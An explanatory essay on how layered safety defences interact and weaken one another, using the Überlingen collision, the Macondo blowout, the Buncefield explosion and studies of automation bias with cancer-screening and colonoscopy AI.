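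The controller did not try to change his instruction because he did not know about the TCAS advice, which was not sent to him automatically. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing crew's radio report overlapped with a call from the Airbus. He had already seen the Tupolev start to descend, taken the problem as solved and turned back to the other workstation. The BFU doubted that, even with the information, he would have had time to work out an instruction that was certain to prevent the collision.

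Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report*, built a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of the controller and both crews. This approach suits the accident because nobody involved had all the information. The controller knew what he had told the Tupolev's crew, they knew that their TCAS advisory conflicted with his instruction, and the Boeing's crew knew that they were descending.

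Why the Tupolev's commander chose the controller is less certain. The BFU listed three possible reasons:

- He had high expectations of air traffic control and was not inclined to question it.
- He doubted that TCAS advice entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction.
- He did not know that TCAS would normally be giving the other aircraft the opposite advice.

The BFU could not tell which of these applied, or whether they all did. The case for coupling does not depend on why the commander preferred the controller's instruction. If the crew would have climbed without that instruction, then it changed how the TCAS layer performed. The BFU assumed that they would have climbed, which is reasonable because they had been expecting to take avoiding action and would have had only the TCAS instruction to follow.

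Official documents had not settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The airline's manual gave air traffic control priority in avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. "Backup" could mean a last resort that overrides everything else, as the designers of TCAS intended, or a spare for when no controller is available. The Tupolev's pilots had learned about TCAS in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted the system.

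Not every lapse that night came from relying on another layer. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory about a minute before the collision, which the BFU found acceptable. Neither of the Boeing's pilots reacted when the Tupolev's crew reported the same height over the radio, which the BFU found understandable. It saw no sign that the Boeing's crew had become complacent or relied too heavily on automation.

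TCAS could also reverse its advice during an encounter, but only under strict conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. These conditions keep the system from reversing so often that pilots stop trusting it. Both aircraft were descending at similar heights, so the encounter never met the conditions. EUROCONTROL calculated that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal and enough separation, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new advice.

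The BFU's first recommendation came three months after the collision. It asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It later proposed sending TCAS advice to controllers automatically and showing them when their own alert was unavailable. These measures change how existing layers interact instead of adding new ones. The first stops one layer from giving way to another, and the other two show controllers what the other layers are doing. The BFU also wanted at least two controllers on active duty at all times, the kind of remedy that the Swiss cheese drawing most readily brings to mind.

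### Past its sell-by date?

Reason took part in the 2004 workshop, where he asked whether the Swiss cheese model was past its sell-by date. Überlingen was an awkward case for his model. A drawing of the accident could have one slice each for the staffing, the ground alert, the controller and TCAS, with a hole in each. It would show the Tupolev crew's decision to descend as a hole in the TCAS slice, but not that the controller slice next to it had made the hole.

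Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, had already objected to this in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). He wrote that layers of defence are neither static nor independent, and that they can "interact, support or erode one another". He thought the comparison with cheese helped convey how complicated failures are and how much effort it takes to keep a system safe, but could not explain where the holes are, why they are there, why they change or how they come to line up. The crew's choice between two instructions is an example of interaction, and the loss of skill that the workshop suspected would be erosion.

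Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, objected that the model is linear. In the drawing, a hazard moves in one direction and reaches the layers one at a time, and each layer either stops it or lets it through. At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS acted within seconds of each other on the same two aircraft. Each produced a workable solution, but together they led both aircraft to descend. Mending the hole in each layer would not have been enough, because part of the problem was how two working layers interacted.

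A simple drawing arguably does not force anyone to think simply. The BFU's analysis has sections headed "Defences" for the control centre and for each cockpit, and it calls TCAS the "last line of defence", yet its investigators still found that the last two layers had prevented each other from working. The layer-by-layer approach did affect how the report presented this finding. It says that the controller's instruction would have worked without TCAS, and twenty pages apart from that, it says that the crew would probably have followed TCAS without the controller. A reader has to combine the two statements to see that either layer might have been enough alone.

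Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model more broadly. They separate objections to its foundations from objections to the drawing or its effect on practice. They also suggest that some of the criticism had non-scientific motives, such as seeking private funding and consulting work. That may be true of some critics, but it is irrelevant to whether layers affect one another. Their better argument is that the model rests on a view of the whole organisation, which critics of the drawing can easily overlook. That view helps explain how managers came to leave one controller alone at night, though it explains less about the final 43 seconds before the collision.

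In 2006, EUROCONTROL published *Revisiting the Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents*, a review by Reason, Hollnagel and Jean Pariès. They concluded that the model was useful for communication but did not explain how the parts of a system depend on each other. Reason had created the model and Hollnagel was among its leading critics, so their shared conclusion is hard to dismiss as an outside attack or as special pleading.

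Anyone who wants to multiply miss rates therefore has to look elsewhere for evidence that the layers are independent.

### Hot cheese

Some later critics tried to revise the model. Li and Thimbleby (2014), in *Hot cheese*, agreed that it was too simple and portrayed complex systems as static, but they noted that its use was still growing, largely because the metaphor was so easy to remember. They therefore wanted a replacement that was more realistic and just as memorable. In their "hot cheese" model, the layers are active and can create hazards of their own.

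TCAS at Überlingen fits this description well. It was meant to prevent collisions, but it moved the Boeing into the path of an aircraft that the controller was already sending down. The hot version of the model gives people reason to ask how a new layer might affect the rest of the system, even when every part works as designed. Someone using the cold version may conclude that another layer can do no harm.

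In the earlier example of the checker and filter, 200 dangerous cases reached the checker, who missed 20 of them if as careful as before. Suppose the filter also creates new dangerous cases that the checker has to catch. If the checker stays as careful, the filter would have to create 800 of them before the pair did as badly as the checker alone. If the checker has relaxed and misses 30%, about 133 are enough. If the new hazards arise after the checker has finished, nobody is left to catch them, and 80 are enough to cancel the filter's benefit even when the checker is as careful as ever. A layer that acts last, as TCAS does, therefore needs the closest scrutiny for hazards it creates.

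The new picture also has drawbacks. The lesson of Reason's drawing is simply to find the holes and mend them. If any layer may cause harm, a manager can no longer tell from the drawing alone whether to add, change or remove a layer. The new picture could also mislead people who apply it to a single dramatic accident. Überlingen shows that TCAS can contribute to a collision, but not that aircraft would be safer without it, since an accident report does not count the collisions that the system prevented. The BFU wanted pilots to keep using TCAS and to obey it more strictly.

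A layer that weakens another layer is different from one that creates hazards. The ground alert in Zurich may have weakened the controllers' skill without ever giving a false warning or putting an aircraft in danger. Drawing the alert as hot would suggest looking for harm in what the alert does, when the damage would be in what the controllers had stopped practising. The two problems also need different remedies. A clear rule about whether to follow TCAS or the controller could have resolved their contradictory instructions, but it would not help a controller who can no longer spot a conflict unaided.

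## Macondo and Buncefield: checks that relied on other checks

The two layers at Überlingen interfered with each other within seconds. Layers can also weaken one another over hours or years, when the people responsible for one check count on another. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in April 2010, a crew misread one check partly because they believed an earlier one had gone well. At the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, staff relied on alarms to know when to stop filling a tank, although the alarms were meant to catch their mistakes.

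### The cement at Macondo

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling an exploratory well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, and its contractor Transocean ran the rig. By 20 April the crew had found oil and gas and were sealing the well so that a production facility could return to it later. That evening oil and gas rushed up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17.

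The sociologist Andrew Hopkins analysed the Macondo accident in his book *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). *Safety barriers* (Størseth, Hauge and Tinmannsvik, 2014), a paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, retells his account of three layers: the cement, a pressure test and the monitoring of the well.

The cement was meant to plug the bottom of the well. Engineers pronounced it a success at 5.45 that morning because as much fluid had come out of the well as they had pumped in, which suggested that no cement had leaked into the surrounding sand. But Hopkins listed three other ways the job could have failed: the lightweight foam cement could have been unstable, left channels of mud behind it, or mixed with the mud. Measuring the returning fluid could not rule out any of these. The document that authorised the well's design had stressed only the risk of losses into the sand, and several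 of the people who signed it had also helped draw up the plan.

A team was on the rig ready to run a cement bond log, which checks the quality of the cement. Once the engineers had declared success, the log seemed unnecessary, and the team went home without running it. Saving money was another reason to skip it, as the well was 38 days late and about $58 million over budget.

The engineers had also made the cement harder to place by choosing a well design that was cheaper and would make production easier. Howard Duhon, an engineer who reviewed Hopkins's book in JPT's *Group Decision Making*, wrote that they accepted this because they expected a later check to find any bad cement and the crew to repair it, so they thought they were risking money, not lives. Duhon guessed that they had the bond log in mind. If so, they accepted a harder cement job because they expected the log to catch any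 fault, and then cancelled the log because the cement seemed good.

### Reading the pressure test

The next check was a negative pressure test. Drilling mud is heavy, and its weight holds back the oil and gas. To test the cement without relying on the mud, the crew replaced some of it with lighter seawater, closed the blowout preventer (a set of valves that can seal the well) and released the trapped pressure. If the cement was sound, the pressure should then have stayed at zero.

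According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the crew saw pressure or flow from the well four times over three hours, and each time the pressure in the drill pipe rose again. A respected supervisor reportedly attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal squeezed the fluid below it. Investigators later found nothing to support the idea. The crew then tried a second pipe, the kill line, and saw no flow from it for 30 minutes. They accepted this as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. Both pipes were supposed to open into the same space, so the two readings should have matched. Dense fluid left in the wrong place had probably blocked the kill line.

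Hopkins blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A few days earlier, engineers had drawn a decision diagram that assumed the well would pass the test. The first draft of the work plan for 20 April did not mention the test. BP's night-shift supervisor remembered taking part in about 50 such tests, none of which had failed as far as he knew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also saw strong signs of confirmation bias and listed the apparent success of the cement as one likely source.

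An earlier check can do more harm than good if it leads people to dismiss warnings from a later one. Suppose that the check on the cement misses 20% of bad cement jobs, and that a crew with no opinion about the cement would miss 5% of them in the pressure test. Multiplying these rates suggests that 1% of bad jobs would get past both checks. But suppose that a crew who have heard that the cement is good explain away half of the alarming readings they would otherwise have acted on. Their miss rate rises to 52.5%, and 10.5% of bad jobs get past both checks, about twice as many as with the pressure test alone. With these figures, the first check makes matters worse once crews explain away more than about a fifth of those readings. Testing the crew on a simulator would not reveal the problem unless the trainers first told them that the cement was good.

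The crew had other reasons to expect the well to pass, however. They had regained control of it several times before, and it had passed a different pressure test earlier that day. The supervisors also changed shifts in the middle of the negative test. According to Hopkins, the drillers teased anyone who asked a naive question and found it funny that one of BP's supervisors would not accept the bladder effect. The blocked kill line also made the well look safe when it was not, which might have fooled even a crew with no opinion about the cement. The case for coupling at this step is good but circumstantial, because several of those involved died in the explosion and we cannot know how a crew who had heard that the cement was doubtful would have read the test.

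### Watching the well

The crew judged the well sound, opened the blowout preventer and began replacing the rest of the mud with seawater. The cement was not holding, so the only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, which was now open. Somebody had to notice oil or gas entering the well in time to close the preventer.

Crews normally monitor a well by comparing the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. To save time, the Transocean crew sent the outflow straight to a supply vessel, bypassing the tank where they could have measured it. A mudlogger, a contractor who helps monitor the well, complained that this made monitoring impossible, but the drillers ignored the complaint. A later discharge caused the same problem for the mudlogger on the next shift.

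Hopkins thought the drillers behaved this way because they regarded the job as finished. Engineers had declared the cement good, the well had passed its pressure test, and workers were arriving to clean the tanks. A supervisor from the rig later said of this stage of any well, "You are thinking ahead to your next job." But Hopkins also suggested that bypassing the tank was normal on the Deepwater Horizon. If so, the crew might have done it whatever they thought of the cement, and their poor monitoring would be weaker evidence of coupling than the misread test. The test still mattered, because a crew who believed the well had failed the test would not have kept removing the mud.

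For almost an hour, nobody noticed that oil and gas were entering the well. After mud and gas burst onto the deck, the crew had nine minutes before the first explosion. They closed the blowout preventer, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that it sealed the well just before the explosion. By then gas was already above it, in the pipe leading up to the rig.

A blowout preventer that works perfectly can still be useless if people trigger it too late. Suppose that only the crew can trigger it, that they miss 10% of dangerous inflows, and that the valves fail to seal the well 1% of the time. Someone who counts the crew and the valves as two independent layers will expect 0.1% of inflows to get through. The true figure is 10.9%, because the valves can't stop an inflow that the crew miss. The mistake is to count two layers when a failure of either one lets the inflow through, and it occurs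 here even though no one has relaxed or trusted anybody too much.

One more layer might have helped during those nine minutes. The crew could send fluid from the well either overboard or into a separator that removes gas from the mud. They had preset the system to use the separator, as was standard on the rig. Using the separator saved expensive mud, avoided penalties for polluting the sea and had worked in earlier incidents. This time the flow overwhelmed it within a minute, and switching overboard took several steps. Transocean now tells its crews to preset the system to send the flow overboard. The Board warned that companies might drift back to the old setting as they paid fines for spills that, with hindsight, the separator could have prevented.

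### Working to alarms at Buncefield

Buncefield, near Hemel Hempstead in southern England, stored petrol and other fuels that arrived by pipeline. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which the UK regulators published in 2011 after the criminal trials, explains how a tank at the depot overflowed. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912. At 3.05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the reading in the control room stayed flat while the petrol kept rising. By 5.37 it was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded soon after 6.00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

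On paper the tank was well protected:

| Layer | What it was for | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Follow the level and stop the filling in time | Waiting for an alarm |
| Gauge with three alarms | Show the level and warn as it rose | Stuck, so no alarm could sound |
| Independent high-level switch | Shut the pipeline valves automatically | Out of action since a test |
| Emergency stop button on the screen | Close the valves on all the tanks | Never connected |
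| Wall around the tank | Hold any spilled fuel | Leaked after the fire damaged its joints |

The three alarms were meant to warn that a tank was getting too full, but the depot's eight supervisors used them to control ordinary filling, a practice the Competent Authority called "working to alarms". Each supervisor did this differently. Sometimes they let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally even the "high-high" alarm, because they were short of storage space. The depot's written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable.

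An alarm used like this can give much less protection even if its miss rate stays the same. Suppose that a depot fills a tank 200 times a year, that supervisors who follow the level themselves forget to stop one filling in 100, and that the alarm and the switch each fail one time in 100, independently of each other. The alarm is then needed twice a year, the switch once in 50 years, and the tank overflows once in 5,000 years. If the supervisors always wait for the alarm, it is needed 200 times a year and the switch twice a year, and the tank overflows once in 50 years. If the switch is also dead, the tank overflows twice a year, compared with once in 50 years if the supervisors followed the level themselves.

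The supervisors waited for alarms partly to cope with their working conditions, so it would be unfair to call them simply complacent. They worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought their week to 84 hours. The amount of fuel handled by the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. Two of the three pipelines were controlled from elsewhere, and shortly before the explosion the flow in one of them rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Their screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. Some supervisors distrusted the equipment enough to bring in a small alarm clock as an extra reminder, and one asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

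They had good reason to worry about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor. Nobody found out why it kept sticking. Staff did not enter the faults in the electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Rasmussen described this kind of hidden decay, though here the people closest to the fault could see it. All three alarms took their readings from the same gauge, so when it stuck, the alarms stopped working just when they were needed.

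The independent switch failed for an unrelated reason. Technicians tested it by moving a lever, which they then had to padlock in its normal position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. Without the padlock, someone could leave the lever in a position that disabled the switch, or the lever could fall there. The depot had the switch tested regularly, but its staff did not know that a test could leave it disabled.

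According to the Competent Authority, the depot depended more on the switch as the gauge became less reliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. This is true of the equipment, but it explains less about how people behaved. The supervisors did not know that the switch on Tank 912 was not working, so its failure cannot have changed how carefully they watched the gauge. If their belief in the switch had any effect that night, it made a stuck gauge seem less urgent than it was.

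An earlier episode is better evidence that people at the depot were willing to rely on one layer while another was missing. By the first week of April 2004, they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until July. Another busy petrol tank went without a working switch for at least nine months. But the supervisors' workload and the shortage of space might explain the decision just as well as faith in the gauges does.

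According to HSE, one of the two regulators, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The official report drew a lesson for designers that was already clear from an earlier refinery disaster in Texas City. Protection against overfilling should be independent of the equipment staff use for routine monitoring and should not depend on anyone responding to an alarm. An automatic switch meets both requirements, as long as someone makes sure it still works.

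### Why people lean on a safeguard

Operators elsewhere have treated safeguards in much the same way. Busby and Hughes (2003), in *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, examined the 50 most recent accident reports that an association of drilling contractors had published. They identified 116 barriers, their term for layers, could infer what had undermined 112 of them, and sorted the causes into 45 types.

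In one case, a designer had added an automatic cut-off for times when the operator forgot to stop filling a tank. The operator reasoned that the cut-off made it safe to walk away and do something else. Busby and Hughes point out that both people understood how the device worked. But the designer saw it as extra protection, while the operator saw it as a chance to save effort, and more training on how it worked would not have settled that disagreement. Such devices are usually not reliable enough to do the job alone, because designers expect them to deal only with occasional lapses.

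Designers can also rely on one safety layer to justify weakening another. Some offshore engineers fitted automatic valves that shut off the flow when the pressure in a well rose too high. They then specified smaller, cheaper pipes that could not withstand the highest pressure they expected, reasoning that the valves would protect the pipes. Their risk analysis showed a lower risk overall, but Busby and Hughes noted that some of these valves had since failed. At Macondo, the engineers similarly accepted a more difficult cement job because they believed a later check would catch any problem.

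A regulator also told Busby and Hughes that designers tended to assume maintenance would take barriers out of service at unrelated times, so they multiplied the small probabilities that each would be unavailable. But maintenance teams often found it convenient to service several barriers together, creating a common-cause failure that left the installation with no defences.

Many of the 45 types had nothing to do with one layer responding to another. Harmful powder swirled round a pair of safety glasses, for example, and a thick liquid clogged a drain valve. The study does not report how many cases involved behavioural coupling or give any probabilities. Its authors also warned that people who write accident reports misremember events, benefit from hindsight and have reasons to present the past in a particular way. The study does establish that reliance on a cut-off was not peculiar to Buncefield,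 since drillers had relied on one before 2003.

The SINTEF researchers focused more on how reliance spreads through an organisation. In their reading of Macondo, the engineers' verdict on the cement became an assumption behind everybody else's work. Confirmation bias, pressure to agree and respect for experienced colleagues then spread it from one layer to the next. Group decisions made this easier, because so many people approved each one that nobody felt personally responsible. Størseth and colleagues therefore wanted companies to examine how people influence one another at each barrier, and doubted that training individuals would be enough.

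Their paper offers no new data, and it treats two kinds of reliance as one, though they need different remedies. It describes each defence at Macondo as relying on the next one to deal with the risk. That fits the engineers who expected a later check to find bad cement, but the crew who misread the pressure test were relying on an earlier check. To remedy the crew's kind of reliance, someone who has not heard the verdict on the cement could read the test. The engineers would instead need to plan the cement job as if no later check existed.

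Adding more layers can increase both kinds of reliance. Hoffman and Wilkinson (2011), in *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, looked at the safety plan for a rig similar to the Deepwater Horizon. The plan listed about 45 barriers against oil or gas entering the well, which was only one of 20 hazards on the rig. They argued that a long list can make managers complacent and produce more reports than anyone can interpret, so that broken barriers go unnoticed. They thought that beyond some number, another barrier might do more harm than good. They based this on cause-and-effect diagrams and did not measure that number. Checking every pair of layers for reliance would also take a lot of work, since 45 barriers make 990 pairs.

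### Dominoes and cheese

Macondo is also an awkward case in an argument between Leveson and Hopkins about Reason's model. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, called the Swiss cheese model a "mostly graphical" variation on much older accident models. In the best known of these, from 1931, H. W. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five falling dominoes. The first four stood for a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, and the accident itself. In an earlier book, Leveson had written that Reason "reinvented the domino model" using slices of cheese.

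Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replied that the two models involve different kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last if nothing interferes. In Reason's model, each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins is right about this difference. Leveson also found it unclear how the cheese could represent a combination of failures, but a row of aligned holes represents one.

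Leveson's other criticism, that the model assumes independent barriers, is hard to reconcile with the comparison to dominoes. Each domino falls because the one before it fell, so dominoes are not independent. It is hard to see how the same drawing could make failures look unconnected and also make each failure look like the inevitable result of the last.

In defending the model, Hopkins wrote that if barriers are independent and each rarely fails, the chance that all will fail together is exceedingly small. He conceded in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, but added that "this is not the fault of the model". Sometimes, he wrote, the collapse of one barrier causes the rest to collapse, and he cited a chapter of his own book on Macondo as an example. So his best-known case looks more like a row of dominoes than his reply to Leveson suggests. The resemblance is limited,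 because the verdict on the cement made the pressure test easier to misread but did not make a misreading inevitable. One of BP's supervisors went on doubting the explanation for the pressure.

Someone who multiplies miss rates because the slices look separate is misusing the model, since Reason never claimed that they were independent. Hopkins's defence of the model is sound in that case. But even when used carefully, the drawing cannot show one slice changing another, which is the gap that Überlingen exposed. Hopkins reprints two versions from Reason's 1997 book. The simpler one shows only slices and holes. The fuller one traces weak barriers back to conditions in the workplace and the organisation, which supports Larouzee and Le Coze's defence of the model as a view of the whole system. It could show the cost pressure at Macondo or the overwork at Buncefield well, since each affected several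 layers. But neither version shows one barrier acting on another. An investigator could use the fuller drawing correctly, list the budget, the shift change and the teasing as causes of the misread test, and still leave out the verdict on the cement.

Reason's model leaves out the links between barriers, which is a smaller fault than getting them wrong, but its users should not conclude that the barriers are independent. Hopkins used the model and still found the links between the barriers at Macondo, because he kept asking why each one had failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also analysed the accident in terms of barriers, and it stressed that a blowout preventer depends on a crew who notice trouble early. After an accident, investigators have witnesses and records that lead them to look for such links. Someone designing a new plant has neither, and may have only a drawing with slices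 to count, so the omission matters most in design.

Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that models based on chains of events have trouble representing feedback. At Buncefield, waiting for the alarms did no harm as long as they worked, so supervisors had little reason to go back to monitoring the tank level themselves, and the depot came to depend on the alarms more than its designers had intended. A chain of failures cannot represent this, because the dependence grew while nothing was failing.

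She added that engineers who think in chains tend to respond by adding spare parts, which can cause new problems. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in case one contained an error. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions.

### Accidents and ordinary days

These cases cannot show how common behavioural coupling is, just as Rasmussen's four disasters could not show how fast defences usually decay. Suppose that crews relax in 5% of operations because they trust another check, and that this makes an accident ten times as likely. About a third of accidents would then involve a relaxed crew. The same would be true if crews relaxed in a third of operations and relaxing had no effect on safety. Someone who read only accident reports could not tell these two situations apart, however many they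 read.

Hopkins defends hindsight by arguing that investigators look for what would have prevented the accident, which is easier when they know the outcome, and are not trying to predict the future. That is a fair defence of the work on Macondo, where a sceptical reading of the pressure test would probably have saved the rig. But it does not help anyone who needs a conditional miss rate, which requires knowing how often crews in the same position read the test correctly. BP's supervisor remembered about 50 tests without a failure, but that does not show how a crew behaves when a well is leaking.

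Investigators sometimes find part of the missing information. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that at the Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, staff had exceeded the operating limits in all 18 previous start-ups of the unit involved. None of those start-ups caused an explosion, and the company did not investigate them. Exceeding the limits was therefore normal practice, and it cannot by itself explain why the unit exploded during that start-up and not during an earlier one.

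Companies could collect this kind of information before an accident. A fuel depot could record, for every filling, whether a supervisor decided to stop it or an alarm went off first. After a few months, managers would know how much their staff had come to depend on the alarm, even if no tank had overflowed. At Buncefield, staff did not even reliably record the occasions when the gauge stuck.

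## Doctors who screen for cancer alongside software

Cancer screening provides the ordinary cases that accident reports leave out. A radiologist who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) makes the same decision thousands of times, and biopsies and later check-ups show which women had cancer. Researchers can have doctors read the same images with and without cancer-detection software to measure how a human layer changes when a machine layer is present.

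### Two miss rates for one doctor

In most of these studies the software filters nothing out. It marks suspicious areas on an image or gives the image a score, and a doctor still looks at every image and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A cancer therefore gets through whenever the doctor misses it, even if the software found it. If the software misses a share *f* of the cancers, the share that the pair misses is

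(1 − *f*) × *r* + *f* × *w*

Here *r* is the doctor's miss rate on cancers that the software marked, and *w*, the doctor's conditional miss rate, is the miss rate on cancers that the software failed to mark.

Neither figure means much until researchers know how often doctors miss the same cancers unaided. Software tends to fail on images that are hard for people too, so only a rise in *w* above the unaided figure would suggest behavioural coupling. Doctors may also get used to software and then have to work without it, so researchers need to measure their miss rate on those days separately.

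### Cancers that the software missed

In an early UK trial of such software, fifty readers read 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the program's marks and once without. On average they did equally well both times. But the program had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set. It had 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and the program had missed 20 of the 30. Twenty readers from the original trial worked through the set with the program's marks and caught only 52% of the cancers. This might have meant only that the cancers were hard to see, so 19 other readers went through the same set without the marks:

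| Cancers in the set | Caught with the software | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that it marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 that it did not mark at all | 21% | 46% |

Readers without the software missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly and, on average, about 43% of the 20 cancers it had missed. People and the software had trouble with many of the same images, which is a shared blind spot. Readers with the software missed about 61% of those 20 cancers, and coupling might explain the extra 18 percentage points.

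Six senior readers later looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six raised both groups' scores, but the readers with software still caught fewer of the unmarked cancers, 33% compared with 54% for the readers without it.

The comparison's weakness is that the two groups were different readers who had not been randomly assigned. The readers with software recalled fewer women in every category, including healthy women and women whose cancers the program had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, because the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

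Alberdi and colleagues suggested that a missing mark could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader might stop searching too soon, or might notice something odd but decide it was harmless because the program had not marked it. The program put about two marks on the average case, so a case with none was reassuring. Relying on the absence of marks is reasonable if the program rarely misses a cancer. These readers had learned in the earlier trial that the program was fairly good, and nobody told them it would do much worse on the new set.

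According to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis of the original trial's data found that the program had improved results for some readers and cases and worsened them for others, which the trial's average did not show.

### The same doctors, with and without AI

More recent software is much better at finding cancer, but doctors still seem to rely on it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided comparing different people by having the same ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This tendency to favour an automated suggestion is usually called "automation bias".

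Cameras tracked the readers' eyes, which settled on 0.44 points a second when they read the missed cancers with AI, down from 0.47. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism. That seems too strong, since the readers' eyes settled only 6% less often, while the number of cancers they caught fell by nearly half. The readers may instead have looked at the cancer and then dismissed it.

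Readers also did better with the AI on healthy women it had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman, whose images the AI had marked in three places. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm on her images when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The highest score on the AI's marks was 35 out of 100, so perhaps the low scores reassured the readers. Or they may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall on the missed cancers.

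A wrong answer from software may mislead a doctor more than a missing mark does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

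Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost nearly half its accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, points out that the system was simulated. The study therefore measured radiologists' trust in what they believed was AI. The radiologists also received a suggestion for every image, so the results do not show how they would have rated the same images alone.

A study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, gives clearer evidence of coupling. In half of the cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, the six radiologists saw the advice only after reading the images themselves. They changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 61 of those 180 cases, or 34%. A shared blind spot cannot explain these changes, because the radiologists had already read the images correctly. When the advice came first, they followed it 36%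 of the time. Pesapane's article for trainees recommends reading the images before opening the AI output as the easiest protection against being swayed, but this made very little difference in the study. Heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI helped more, cutting both rates by about half.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, so hospitals record the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. If this share falls while the patients stay much the same, the doctor is probably missing more of them.

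Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

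On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, 3 percentage points more than on days without it and 3 points less than before they had AI, though the second difference could easily be chance. If their unaided performance fell, a trial that compares the same doctors on AI and non-AI days will overstate the AI's usefulness. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that this might explain part of the benefit in earlier trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cited a pooled analysis of 44 such trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. She replied that nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from a decline in unaided performance without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using AI.

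The Polish result has a serious rival explanation. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered detection on days with and without AI, which would be an outside cause rather than coupling. The study had no comparison centres with the same surge of patients but no AI, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. It also lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

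"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if the AI was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues argued that the passage of time was unlikely to have affected the results, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that a few months of using AI reduced their skill. They more likely became less attentive or less motivated. Attention can come back quickly, unlike the skill that Zurich's controllers may have lost.

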